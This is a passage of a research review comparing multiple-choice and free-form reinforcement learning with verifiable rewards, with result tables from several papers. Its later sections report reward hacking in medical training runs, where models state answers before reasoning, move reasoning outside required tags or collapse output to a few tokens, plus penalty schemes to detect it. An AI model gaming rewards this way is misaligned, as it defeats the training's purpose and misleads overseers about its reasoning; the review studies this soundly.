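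Training on choices alone caused what Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in response length. The text after the model's reasoning stayed very short, much shorter than when they trained the same kind of model to write full responses. This is unsurprising, since a response that only has to name A or B can be a line long. The plotted lengths come from the training tasks, so they don't show how far the effect carries over to other requests, such as writing a story, but Zhang and colleagues considered the collapse serious enough to change the method.

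Their remedy was to add a small amount of ordinary writing practice. On 5% of a set of prompts, the policy writes a full response, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores it. The policy then maximises

choice reward + 0.1 × reward-model score

with each term averaged over its own prompts. The comparison runs used the reward model on every prompt, with the same number of training samples and the same computing budget. The scores below are averages over seven tests of conversation, creative writing and following instructions.

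| Model | Untrained | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two are reasoning models and gained 3.3 and 2.3 points over training with the reward model. The third, which is not a reasoning model, gained half a point. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model must already reason well to benefit. Almost half of the largest gain comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41.

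The preference data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The team also trained the Qwen-based reasoning model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so, without sampling or reasoning. The resulting model averaged 33.77, about one point above the untrained model. The model apparently learned more from having to reason about a choice than from imitating the preferred text.

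However, much of the gain may come from the small writing component. The model averaged 35.60 when the writing prompts came from the same preference datasets as the choice questions, and 40.76 when they came from a more varied collection. The choice questions were the same in both runs, so replacing about 1,000 prompts added 5.2 points, more than the whole advantage over the reward model. The comparisons don't include a run on those 1,000 prompts alone, which would show how much the choice questions contribute.

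### Multiple-choice tasks from textbooks and web pages

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, makes multiple-choice questions from text that wasn't written as an exam. It starts with a passage that contains reasoning, such as a proof, a textbook solution or a piece of code. GPT-5 removes several consecutive steps and writes distractors that resemble them in style and length. The policy sees the passage with the gap and picks the option that fills it. This produced over 700,000 tasks from material that RLVR usually can't use, including proofs from a mathematics forum and programming problems without test cases.

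One of their examples is a worked solution explaining what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulphate, with one equation missing. The right option shows ammonia reacting with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. Two of the three distractors printed with it have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on each side, so a policy can reject them by counting. The text before the gap says that ammonia generates hydroxide, which rules out the third. Choosing the right option is easier than writing the equation, though a policy still has to read the solution closely.

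To choose the number of options, Lu and colleagues tested the tasks on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. With three options, most of the mathematics tasks were too easy, because the model eliminated options by looking for flaws in them instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options and 16 attempts at each task, the model gave both right and wrong answers on over 70% of the tasks, and the team chose this version.

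They also tried leaving out the options and having the model write the missing steps, with another model as judge. The model failed all 16 attempts on more than 83% of these tasks, mainly because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. Such failures to follow instructions are weak evidence of whether the model could have supplied the steps, but the tasks were still useless for training.

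Lu and colleagues count a task as effective if a model answers it correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. By that measure, their data contains 13 times as many effective tasks for this model as its earlier training set. An unknown part of the difference comes from lucky guesses, since blind guessing among nine options would make 85% of tasks look effective.

The training results are better evidence. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had stopped improving on its original data. With the new tasks added, another 1,100 GPU-hours of training raised its scores by 2.71 points in mathematics, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science. The same amount of training on the old data alone raised them by 0.63, 0.95 and 0.13 points. Most of the 15 tests are free-form, so the model must have learned more than how to choose among options.

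Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving sooner, after about 300 steps. Further training on the old data lowered its mathematics average from 71.65% to 70.36%, while adding the new tasks raised it to 73.83%. The run with the new tasks was longer, with 270 extra steps against 156, but the average on the old data alone was already falling.

These comparisons show that fresh multiple-choice tasks are better than stale data, but not that multiple choice is the best format for the new material, because the only alternative the team tried failed before training began. The free-form questions in the old data also remained in the mixture and may have limited any bad habits the new tasks encouraged.

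The team then applied the method to cybersecurity, where they knew of no open RLVR data. GPT-5 turned noisy web pages into about 180,000 tasks, and the team dropped those that the policy solved in all 16 attempts. After 100 training steps on the remaining tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three security tests rose from 74.55% to 78.99%. More than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test of threat intelligence, where the model's score rose from 63.44% to 73.79%. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

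## What training on one format does to accuracy on the other

The gains from harder or fresher multiple-choice questions don't show how a model would have done if trained on the same questions without options. A direct test requires training one copy of a model on multiple-choice questions and another on the same questions in free form, then testing both copies in both formats. Liu and colleagues come closest to this with their ReVeL conversions. They found that free-form training raised scores in both formats, while multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice scores and lowered free-form ones. Other teams found much smaller differences, largely because their experiments were unlikely to detect this one.

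### The same questions with and without options

Liu and colleagues used ReVeL to rewrite about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a visual reasoning dataset, as free-form questions. They trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on either the multiple-choice or the free-form version. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, batches of 256 questions, up to ten passes through the data and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two more runs for each model added the free-form questions already in ViRL.

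The team then tested all the models on EMMA, MMMU, MME-RealWorld and MMLU-Pro, using both the original questions and ReVeL's rewrites. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests, in percent.

| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, free-form | 7B, with options | 7B, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple-choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
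| Multiple-choice, plus ViRL's free-form questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten, plus ViRL's free-form questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training the 7B model on questions with options raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered its free-form accuracy by 3.8. Training it on the questions rewritten without options raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3.1 points and free-form accuracy by 5.5. The gap between the two formats, 15.2 points before training, grew to 23.1 after training with options and shrank to 12.8 after training without them. The 3B model showed the same pattern but lost less free-form accuracy when trained with options. It did as well on multiple-choice tests after training on the rewritten questions as after training on the originals.

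Free-form accuracy fell on all four tests in both models after multiple-choice training. The 7B model lost 6.6 points each on MMMU and MMLU-Pro and about 1 point on each of the other two. The 3B model lost between 1.0 and 2.6 points per test. With 900 questions in MMMU and 1,000 in the MMLU-Pro sample, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 3B losses are persuasive only because accuracy fell on all four tests.

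The harm seems to come from training only on multiple-choice questions. When Liu and colleagues added ViRL's own free-form questions to the multiple-choice ones, the 7B model's free-form score recovered from 24.7% to 29.5%, slightly above its level before training, and its multiple-choice score stayed at 47.8%. Training on the rewritten questions alone still gave a free-form score 4.5 points higher than training on this mix.

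### How far to trust the free-form scores

Both the free-form training questions and the free-form tests are ReVeL rewrites, which favours the models trained on such rewrites. About half of the rewritten EMMA questions ask for a list of true/false verdicts on the original options, and training on such lists teaches a model how to answer them. This could explain the whole difference on EMMA, where the 7B model scored 17.1% after training on rewrites and 9.1% after training on options. Because lists make up about half of the questions, an advantage of 16 percentage points on them would be enough to produce that 8-point difference.

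The lists can't explain much of the difference on the other tests. They make up 18.2% of MMMU, where the two 7B models scored 37.0% and 25.3%. The two models' accuracy on the lists would have to differ by 64 points to produce that whole difference. Excluding EMMA, the models trained on rewrites still lead the option-trained ones in free form by 9.7 points at 7B and 5.9 points at 3B.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that a policy rewarded only for letters gets worse at putting a number or a name where the checker extracts the answer. This would lower its free-form score even if it could solve as many problems as before.

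Liu and colleagues found smaller losses in free-form accuracy in a smaller experiment in the same paper, where they tested the option-trained models on questions with the options deleted. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model went from 53.4% to 53.6% with options and from 27.6% to 27.0% without them. The 3B model gained 7.9 points with options and lost 0.7 without them. Only the 7B model on MMMU lost much free-form accuracy, falling from 21.4% to 17.1%. The gap between formats widened in this experiment mostly because multiple-choice scores rose.

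The free-form baselines also differ within the paper. The untrained 7B model scores 27.6% on MMLU-Pro in the smaller experiment and 39.0% in the main one, possibly because one deleted the answer options and the other rewrote the questions. That can't explain a second mismatch, in which the same model's score on MMMU with the options deleted is 33.5% in a chart but 21.4% elsewhere. The evidence that multiple-choice training fails to improve free-form accuracy is therefore fairly good, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

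A second dataset provides some support for the benefit of free-form training. After training on rewritten questions from Mixed-R1, the 7B model averaged 47.8% with options and 32.4% without, and the 3B model averaged 39.8% and 29.0%. There is no matching run on the original Mixed-R1 questions for comparison.

Three published models trained on a mixture of formats don't have an unusually large format gap. The gap is 17.2 points for Mixed-R1-7B, 15.7 for VL-Rethinker-7B and 16.4 for R1-OneVision-7B. This holds even for R1-OneVision, whose data is four fifths multiple-choice. The models' training recipes differ in many other ways, but the figures are consistent with the idea that even a modest share of free-form questions limits the harm multiple-choice training does to free-form accuracy.

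### Removing the options from half of a mixture

Akter and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their collection of mathematics and general questions, about half of it multiple-choice, and then trained another copy with the options removed from that half. They again used GRPO with eight rollouts. They checked free-form answers by exact string matching, so they kept only questions with reference answers of ten words or fewer. They also dropped questions that made no sense without their options, so the two runs did not use exactly the same questions.

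The all-free-form run averaged 56.87% over seven tests, 1.21 points higher than the mixture's 55.66%. Akter and colleagues describe this as an improvement on nearly all the tests, but scores fell on three of the seven.

| Test | Mixed formats | All free-form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.18 | 74.61 | +1.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.81 | 54.36 | −0.45 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.07 | 39.09 | +1.02 |
| AGIEval | 59.99 | 59.30 | −0.69 |
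| SuperGPQA | 26.54 | 29.16 | +2.62 |
| MATH-500 | 77.00 | 76.60 | −0.40 |
| AMC23 | 60.00 | 65.00 | +5.00 |

More than half of the average gain comes from AMC23, a set of competition problems. All scores on it are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it has 40 questions and that the gain is two more correct answers. The other six tests improved by an average of 0.6 points. The first five tests in the table are mostly multiple-choice, so removing options from the training data at least did not reduce accuracy there.

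Changing how the model had to state its choice had just as large an effect. On a blend that was three quarters multiple-choice, Akter and colleagues asked one copy of the model for only the letter, and it averaged 54.50%. Another copy, which had to give the letter and the text of the option, averaged 53.30%. The longer format gave exact matching more chances to reject a correct choice. Free-form training probably had the same kind of error, and a more tolerant checker might have made it look better.

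Two further blends differ in both format and subject, so they don't isolate the effect of format. One had two multiple-choice questions for every free-form one and averaged 56.89%. The other reversed the ratio and averaged 57.49%. Because all the mathematics questions were free-form, the first blend was 23% mathematics and the second 44%. The best blend, which averaged 58.12%, was 49% multiple-choice. It scored 77.6% on MATH-500, a point below a run on free-form mathematics alone, so multiple-choice questions in a mixture reduce accuracy in mathematics only slightly.

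### Training on one source at a time

Akter and colleagues got their most dramatic figures by training the same model on six datasets separately, for 250 steps each. The results below are in percent.

| Training source | Format | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.20 | 45.00 | 31.82 | 48.30 |
| MMLU's training questions | Multiple-choice | 69.76 | 38.50 | 32.83 | 22.00 |
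| CrossThink-QA | Multiple-choice | 70.45 | 52.41 | 30.81 | 54.20 |
| Natural Reasoning | Free-form | 68.89 | 31.33 | 33.33 | 68.60 |
| NuminaMath | Free-form | 72.94 | 52.05 | 33.84 | 76.20 |
| CrossThink-Math | Free-form | 53.99 | 28.08 | 18.69 | 77.20 |
| MATH | Free-form | 63.30 | 31.64 | 21.72 | 78.40 |

Training on MMLU cut the MATH-500 score from 48.3% to 22.0% and the AMC23 score from 40% to 5%. The answer options may not be the cause, because the sources differ in subject as well as format. MMLU covers a wide range of academic subjects, and a policy can earn reward on many of its questions by recalling a fact without calculating. Training on the same questions without options might have hurt mathematics just as much, but Akter and colleagues did not test this.

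The rest of the table also suggests that the format was not the main cause. CrossThink-QA is multiple-choice too, and training on it raised the MATH-500 score by 5.9 points. Training on MMLU questions lowered accuracy on the MMLU test by 4.4 points, even though the test matched the training data in both subject and format. Something else about the MMLU questions must have made them poor training material for this model. They may have been too easy or required too little reasoning.

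The effect of free-form training on multiple-choice accuracy depends heavily on the data. Training on CrossThink-Math lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points and its GPQA Diamond score to 18.69%. A model that had only forgotten some science would still score about 25% on GPQA Diamond by guessing among the four options, so many of the responses probably contained no letter that the checker could read. Training on NuminaMath, which also consists of free-form mathematics, raised the MMLU-Pro score by 7 points.

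### Medical questions tested with options

Guo and colleagues, who were mainly interested in better distractors, also trained on three free-form versions of MedQA for comparison. For the first, they removed the options from every question. For the second, they dropped the questions that a language model judged unanswerable without options, then removed the options from the rest. For the third, they had a language model rewrite each question. All runs used the same training settings. The averages cover the team's five medical tests.

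| Training questions | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2-7B, MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% | 49.25% | 62.14% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% | 48.70% | 65.20% |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed | 40.89% | 50.91% | 48.00% | 65.04% |
| Rewritten by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% | 48.39% | 64.41% |

For Qwen2-7B, the training format made almost no difference to average accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 1.0 to 1.5 points higher with free-form training than with multiple-choice training. The largest gain for Llama was on MedQA's own multiple-choice test, where free-form training led by 2.3 to 3.1 points. This is surprising because Llama was so sensitive to a mismatch between the number of options in training and testing.

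Removing the options from every question worked about as well as dropping the unsuitable questions first, probably because the policy almost never answers an unsuitable question correctly, so under GRPO these questions only waste computing time.

These runs provide little evidence about free-form ability because four of the five tests show answer options. The fifth, PubMedQA, is classed as a short-answer test, but its only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so a model can guess correctly more easily than on four-option questions. On PubMedQA, models trained on the free-form versions scored between 1.3 points below and 1.0 point above those trained on the original questions.

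### From mathematical expressions to multiple choice

In a larger project, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained four models only on questions whose answers are very hard to guess. They built the Principia Collection, 248,000 synthetic problems in graduate-level mathematics and physics. Each answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the verifier.

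All four improved on tests in other formats. Their scores rose by 12.3 to 25.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, and by 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024, whose answers are whole numbers. On PrincipiaBench, the team's own test of the trained skill, the average gains were 7.2 to 18.4 points.

These gains are measured against each model before reinforcement learning, so they show that free-form training can improve multiple-choice scores, but not that it improves them more than training with options does. Three of the four models were base models, which do not yet follow instructions reliably, so part of their gain on GPQA Diamond may come from learning to finish a response with a readable answer, which almost any reinforcement learning would teach. The models from Aggarwal and colleagues also beat several published models built on the same base models, but those models used different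 data and training methods.

The best results came from a run that left out multiple-choice data and used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Unless the omitted questions match the remaining ones in subject and difficulty, leaving them out changes more than the format. A cleaner test would have kept the same questions and removed only the answer options.

The choice of verifier strongly affects measured accuracy for answers of this kind. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a common rule-based checker, and OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts on whether two expressions were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. A weak checker could therefore make free-form training look worse than it is, and a comparison with multiple choice would then partly reflect the checker's errors.

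The team left out answer options because of results from models it had not trained. On SuperGPQA questions with mathematical expressions as answers, removing the options lowered o3's score from 69.10% to 62.90% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.33% to 55.58%. The paper also reports the two lower figures as the models' scores on all of PrincipiaBench, which includes three other sources, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

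### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Comparisons of the two training formats give more consistent results when multiple-choice and free-form tests are considered separately. The next table shows how many points higher or lower a model scored after free-form training than after training that included answer options.

| Experiment | Free-form questions in the run with options | Difference on multiple-choice tests | Difference on other tests |
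|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | None | −1.0 | +9.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | None | +0.2 | +8.3 |
| Akter and colleagues | About half | +0.8 | +2.3, mathematics only |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama | None | +1.0 to +1.6 | +0.5 to +1.0, yes/no/maybe |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2 | None | −0.3 to +0.05 | −1.3 to +0.4, yes/no/maybe |

The training format barely changes accuracy on multiple-choice tests. No difference exceeds 1.6 points, and the two largest losses from training without answer options are 1.0 and 0.3 points. For a developer who cares only about these tests, converting questions to free-form is therefore unlikely to help or hurt much.

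A large difference appears only when a model trains solely on multiple-choice questions and is then tested on free-form ones, a combination that only Liu and colleagues tried. Half of the data in Akter and colleagues' mixed run was free-form, including all of the mathematics, so the model had plenty of practice in the format of the mathematics tests. Guo and colleagues trained only on multiple-choice questions but had no test with truly open answers. Neither result contradicts the loss of free-form accuracy that Liu and colleagues report.

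The subject matter is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained on questions about images, but the harm from options does not seem specific to images, since the 7B model lost as much free-form accuracy on the text-only MMLU-Pro as on MMMU. Differences in how answers were checked may explain more, since exact matching probably held back the free-form run by Akter and colleagues.

### Why gains on Qwen models need a control

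Liu et al. and Akter et al. compared formats only on Qwen models. This is a weakness because *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed that training with random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score on MATH-500. A gain over the untrained model therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the questions. Training on the same questions with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on correct rewards, and repeating the comparison on another family of models would show whether the result is specific to Qwen.

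The bias from GRPO's clipping is one proposed cause of such gains, but the training settings in these studies limit its possible effect. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the response. If the policy is updated only once per batch, the two are equal, so nothing is clipped. Guo and colleagues made one update per batch, and the batch sizes that Akter and colleagues report imply that they did too. Liu and colleagues made two updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the second.

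Another possible cause is prior exposure to test questions, which Guo and colleagues suspected in Qwen2.5 and which these settings do not prevent. If a model's pretraining data included a test, a little training in either format may be enough to make it produce the answers.

Comparing two trained copies of the same model removes part of the problem, since both can benefit from such effects. The copy trained on multiple-choice questions may benefit more, though, because lucky guesses on questions too hard for the policy produce far more updates in that format, giving random rewards more chances to affect the model.

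Random rewards are known to raise Qwen models' scores, so this objection applies less to the drop in free-form accuracy after multiple-choice training than to the gains, such as the 5.5 points that the 7B model gained from rewritten questions. Outside the Qwen family, Llama did slightly better on multiple-choice tests after free-form training, and OctoThinker-8B, the only non-Qwen model that Aggarwal and colleagues trained, gained 15.2 points on PrincipiaBench. Neither experiment tested whether a non-Qwen model loses free-form accuracy when trained only on multiple-choice questions.

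## What option-based training does to the written reasoning

Accuracy scores alone don't show whether multiple-choice training makes a model reason worse, but the reasoning it writes gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked this reasoning in *Med-RLVR* as they trained a small model on medical exam questions. Partway through training, the model began stating its answer first and writing much less reasoning.

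### Six stages of one training run

The team used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no training in following instructions, on 10,178 questions from MedQA. They used the version of the dataset with more than four options per question, including "none of the above". They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A response in the right layout earned 1 for a correct letter and 0 for a wrong one, and a response with a faulty layout earned −1.

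| Stage, as the team names it | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Format failure | Brief responses without the required tags |
| Verbose formatter | Tagged but wordy responses |
| Concise structurer | Tagged responses with more concise reasoning |
| Direct answer hacker | The answer at the start of the thinking, with far less reasoning |
| Step-by-step exploit | Long reasoning before the thinking tags |
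| Reintegrated reasoning | Concise reasoning inside the tags again, with some hacking left |

The last stage brought back only part of the reasoning. One question concerns a man with chest pain and asthma who needs a second drug besides aspirin. As a "concise structurer", the model dismissed each of the four wrong options as "not the best choice for this patient". It recommended beta-blockers and then rejected propranolol, also a beta-blocker, without mentioning the asthma that makes it risky. In the last stage, the model no longer contradicted itself, but it didn't compare the options either. It wrote just two sentences, saying that the man needed an antiplatelet drug and that clopidogrel is a common one.

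The trained model matched a supervised model on MedQA and beat it by about 8 points on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues infer that the supervised model relied on shortcuts. However, they had trained that model to give answers without any reasoning, so the gain may come largely from reasoning at test time. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show how either model would do on free-form questions.

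### Separating the options from the tags

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to answer first because multiple-choice questions have so few possible answers. Some sampled responses name the right letter early, and training reinforces them. The team saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model but knew of no such behaviour in mathematics or coding. They did not train on the same questions without options, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

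The reward for layout could also favour short reasoning. Suppose a model is right half the time when it answers immediately, and breaks the layout in 1% of those responses but in 5% of longer ones. The average reward for the short responses is then 0.485, and the longer ones match it only if reasoning raises accuracy to about 56%. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to every token, so it can further discourage long responses.

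Another of the team's experiments suggests that layout is not the whole explanation. When they also penalised wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and the model revealed its answer early more often. If the penalty for a faulty layout stayed the same, penalising wrong answers made accuracy matter more relative to layout, so a model that shortened its reasoning only to avoid the layout penalty should have shortened it less.

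The tags do explain the "step-by-step exploit". In the team's example, the model considers each option in turn before the opening tag, then puts only the answer inside the tags, so the reasoning is present but in the wrong place. A model trained on free-form questions with the same loose layout check could do this too.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas. Late in training, the responses grew very long and the reward dropped. The output then shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for the layout and the answer, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level without any written reasoning. This reward also depended on both the answer and the layout, so the run doesn't show which of them caused the collapse.

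### Penalising answers without reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to prevent both of the habits seen in *Med-RLVR* by adding two penalties to the reward:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right letter in the right layout, 0 for a wrong letter in the right layout, and −1 if both letter and layout are wrong. The definition leaves out a right letter in the wrong layout. A fixed structure penalty applies when too many words come before the thinking tags.

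The answer penalty targets reasoning that only states the answer. In one example, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the entire reasoning is a sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. To detect such cases, a small language model turns the reasoning into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty.

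A correct response with a similarity of 0.8 therefore earns 0.6 instead of 1. With that penalty, unreasoned answers would have to be right 40 percentage points more often than reasoned ones to earn the same average reward. This is a strong incentive to reason whenever the detector works, but the detector does not account for where in the text the answer appears. A model could state its answer first and then add enough explanation to lower the whole text's similarity to the listed phrases. Zhang and colleagues had already tried to penalise early answers, and their model learned to word them differently.

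Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 four-option MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. The hacking rate is the share of responses with either fault.

| Model | Training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro health accuracy | MMLU-Pro health hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
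| Llama-3.2-3B | Without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Qwen's hacking rate fell sharply on both tests. Llama's fell on MedQA but rose on the unfamiliar questions, and each of Llama's changes was ten responses or fewer. The hacking rate relies on the same similarity measure and word count as the penalties, so a lower rate shows that a model avoided the patterns the detector flags, but not that it reasoned better.

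The penalties seem to have mainly corrected the layout. In a separate check on the test questions, the share of responses with too much text before the tags was 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. The share that gave the answer away was at most 1% without the penalties and 0% with them. Because the model rarely answered without reasoning even when there were no penalties, the experiment provides little evidence about how to prevent this.

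Fifteen people also compared responses from the penalised Llama model with those of the untrained one. Tarek and Beheshti report that the raters chose the penalised model's response more than five times as often. Splitting 150 judgments that unevenly among the four possible choices would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27, but the paper gives 13.36, so one of these figures must be wrong. Because the other model was untrained, the comparison also doesn't show whether the penalties improved on ordinary training.

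### AlphaMed and reasoning that survives

Models trained on option letters can continue to write out their reasoning. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaMed from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct, using GRPO on medical multiple-choice questions. A response received a reward of 1 if it ended with the correct letter in a box and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for tags. The trained models still worked through questions in numbered steps before choosing a letter.

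Llama could already reason in steps when asked, and the team relied on this ability to grade the questions before training. The team says that this reasoning emerged from the training, but a safer conclusion is that 300 training steps with rewards only for letters did not remove the ability.

The smaller model's accuracy rose from 58.72% to 76.19% on MedQA and from 13.02% to 22.14% on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six tests. The larger model's rose from 21.32% to 32.56% on MedXpertQA. All six tests limit the possible answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess open-ended tasks.

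They also examined which questions helped most. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model answered each question five times, and the team sorted the questions into six levels by how many attempts were correct. Adding harder questions steadily improved MedXpertQA scores, but accuracy on MedQA and two other tests peaked at moderate difficulty. Training on only the two hardest levels gave the best MedXpertQA score but did worse on the other tests. Lucky guesses probably account for a larger share of the rewards on such questions, which could explain the lower scores but not the gain on MedXpertQA.

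The AlphaMed team found that a model trained on 2,400 of the easiest questions matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained on worked reasoning, on several tests. The team concludes that such tests may be poor measures of reasoning. If so, AlphaMed's own gains may not show better reasoning.

The effect of adding training questions also depended on their source. When the team doubled a training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions, the average score over the six tests rose from 58.96% to 59.88% with MedQA and from 57.41% to 58.76% with MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. With PubMedQA it fell from 55.71% to 55.58%. A program had generated PubMedQA's yes/no training questions from research abstracts, and the reward on them levelled off after about 20 steps.

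Liu and colleagues attribute this to how informative the questions are and suggest question length as a rough measure. Three datasets are too few to establish that, especially since their answers also differ in how easy they are to guess. The early plateau resembles what happened with weak distractors, where the policy soon had little left to learn and its responses became shorter.

AlphaMed and *Med-RLVR* differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any single cause. AlphaMed began with larger, instruction-tuned models, and its reward did not penalise faulty tags separately. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that a larger or already fine-tuned model might be less prone to answering first, and AlphaMed's results are consistent with that.

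### A skill tied to options or a lasting disposition

A model may answer first only when the prompt lists options, in which case the habit would mostly distort exam scores. If the model also answers first without options, the habit would also affect what it tells a patient who describes symptoms and offers no list of diagnoses.

Researchers could test whether the habit is tied to options or is a general disposition by training two copies of a model on the same stems, one with options and one without, and then giving both the same free-form tasks. If the habit is tied to options, both copies should reason alike on these tasks. If it is a disposition, the option-trained copy should commit to an answer earlier, or its reasoning should have less influence on its answer, which researchers can test by altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Further free-form training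 would show how easily the habit disappears.

A short search of preprints found no study that measured answer-first responses or the faithfulness of the reasoning in this way, either right after option-based training or after further free-form training. Such a study may still exist. Several experiments provide indirect evidence.

Models seem to use options in some ways that are specific to the multiple-choice format. For example, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that models scored higher when they saw the options before reasoning. But those tests don't show how training with options changes behaviour in other formats.

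Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, came closest to the comparison described above. They used GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 100,000 mathematics questions. One copy was trained on the questions in free form, and the other on the same questions with five options, four of them written by GPT-4o. The reward covered only accuracy, so a reward for tags can't explain any difference between the copies.

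The two copies still wrote differently when the prompt contained no options. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended user requests, the option-trained copy gave concise, structured answers and tended to consider several approaches early. The free-form copy followed one approach and checked it repeatedly, using the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the option-trained copy. On MATH-500, nearly 85% of the option-trained copy's responses built up from details to a general answer, against about 15% of the free-form copy's.

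This is fairly good evidence that the training format has a lasting effect on style, but it is less clear whether that effect is harmful. Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking a step, but Lee and colleagues also describe the word as repetitive filler, so using it less could mean less checking or less padding. The counts compare the two trained copies only with each other, so they do not show which one moved away from the original model. The team also limited training responses to 2,048 tokens, which is short for reasoning models and may have affected both copies.

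Differences in response length are poor evidence of different dispositions unless the models were trained on the same questions. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with a verifier wrote 434 to 440 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 668 for the base model. When a learned reward model was used, training on mathematics prompts led to answers of 400 tokens, and training on chat prompts led to answers of 729. Length thus depended heavily on how open-ended the training prompts were. The length collapse in VMR-RLVR could also be partly due to the narrowness of the task, not just the options.

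Adding open-ended prompts can prevent this narrowing. *Vero* (2026), which presents a training recipe for visual reasoning, found that reinforcement learning without such prompts made the model's answers short and structured and made it worse at conversation. When training included captioning and instruction-following tasks scored by a language model, the trained model beat the original on three open-ended tests. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of answer options, but its results suggest that developers can preserve fuller answers without removing every multiple-choice question.

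The medical models provide evidence on whether further free-form training can undo the damage. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) rewrote four medical tests in free form and gave them to several models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a version of AlphaMed.

| Model | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before medical training | 43.19% |
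| AlphaMed, trained on options | 9.46% |
| AlphaMed after further free-form training | 38.35% |
| The team's own model, trained on the same questions with options | 46.33% |
| The team's own model, trained on free-form versions | 25.22% |

AlphaMed did far worse than the model it started from, but most of the loss disappeared after more reinforcement learning on free-form questions. Asking AlphaMed to reason before answering raised its accuracy to 24.46%, while the same request barely affected the original Qwen model. Much of the problem therefore seems to be how AlphaMed responds by default rather than what it knows. The team did not analyse the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model answered too early or just presented its answers badly.

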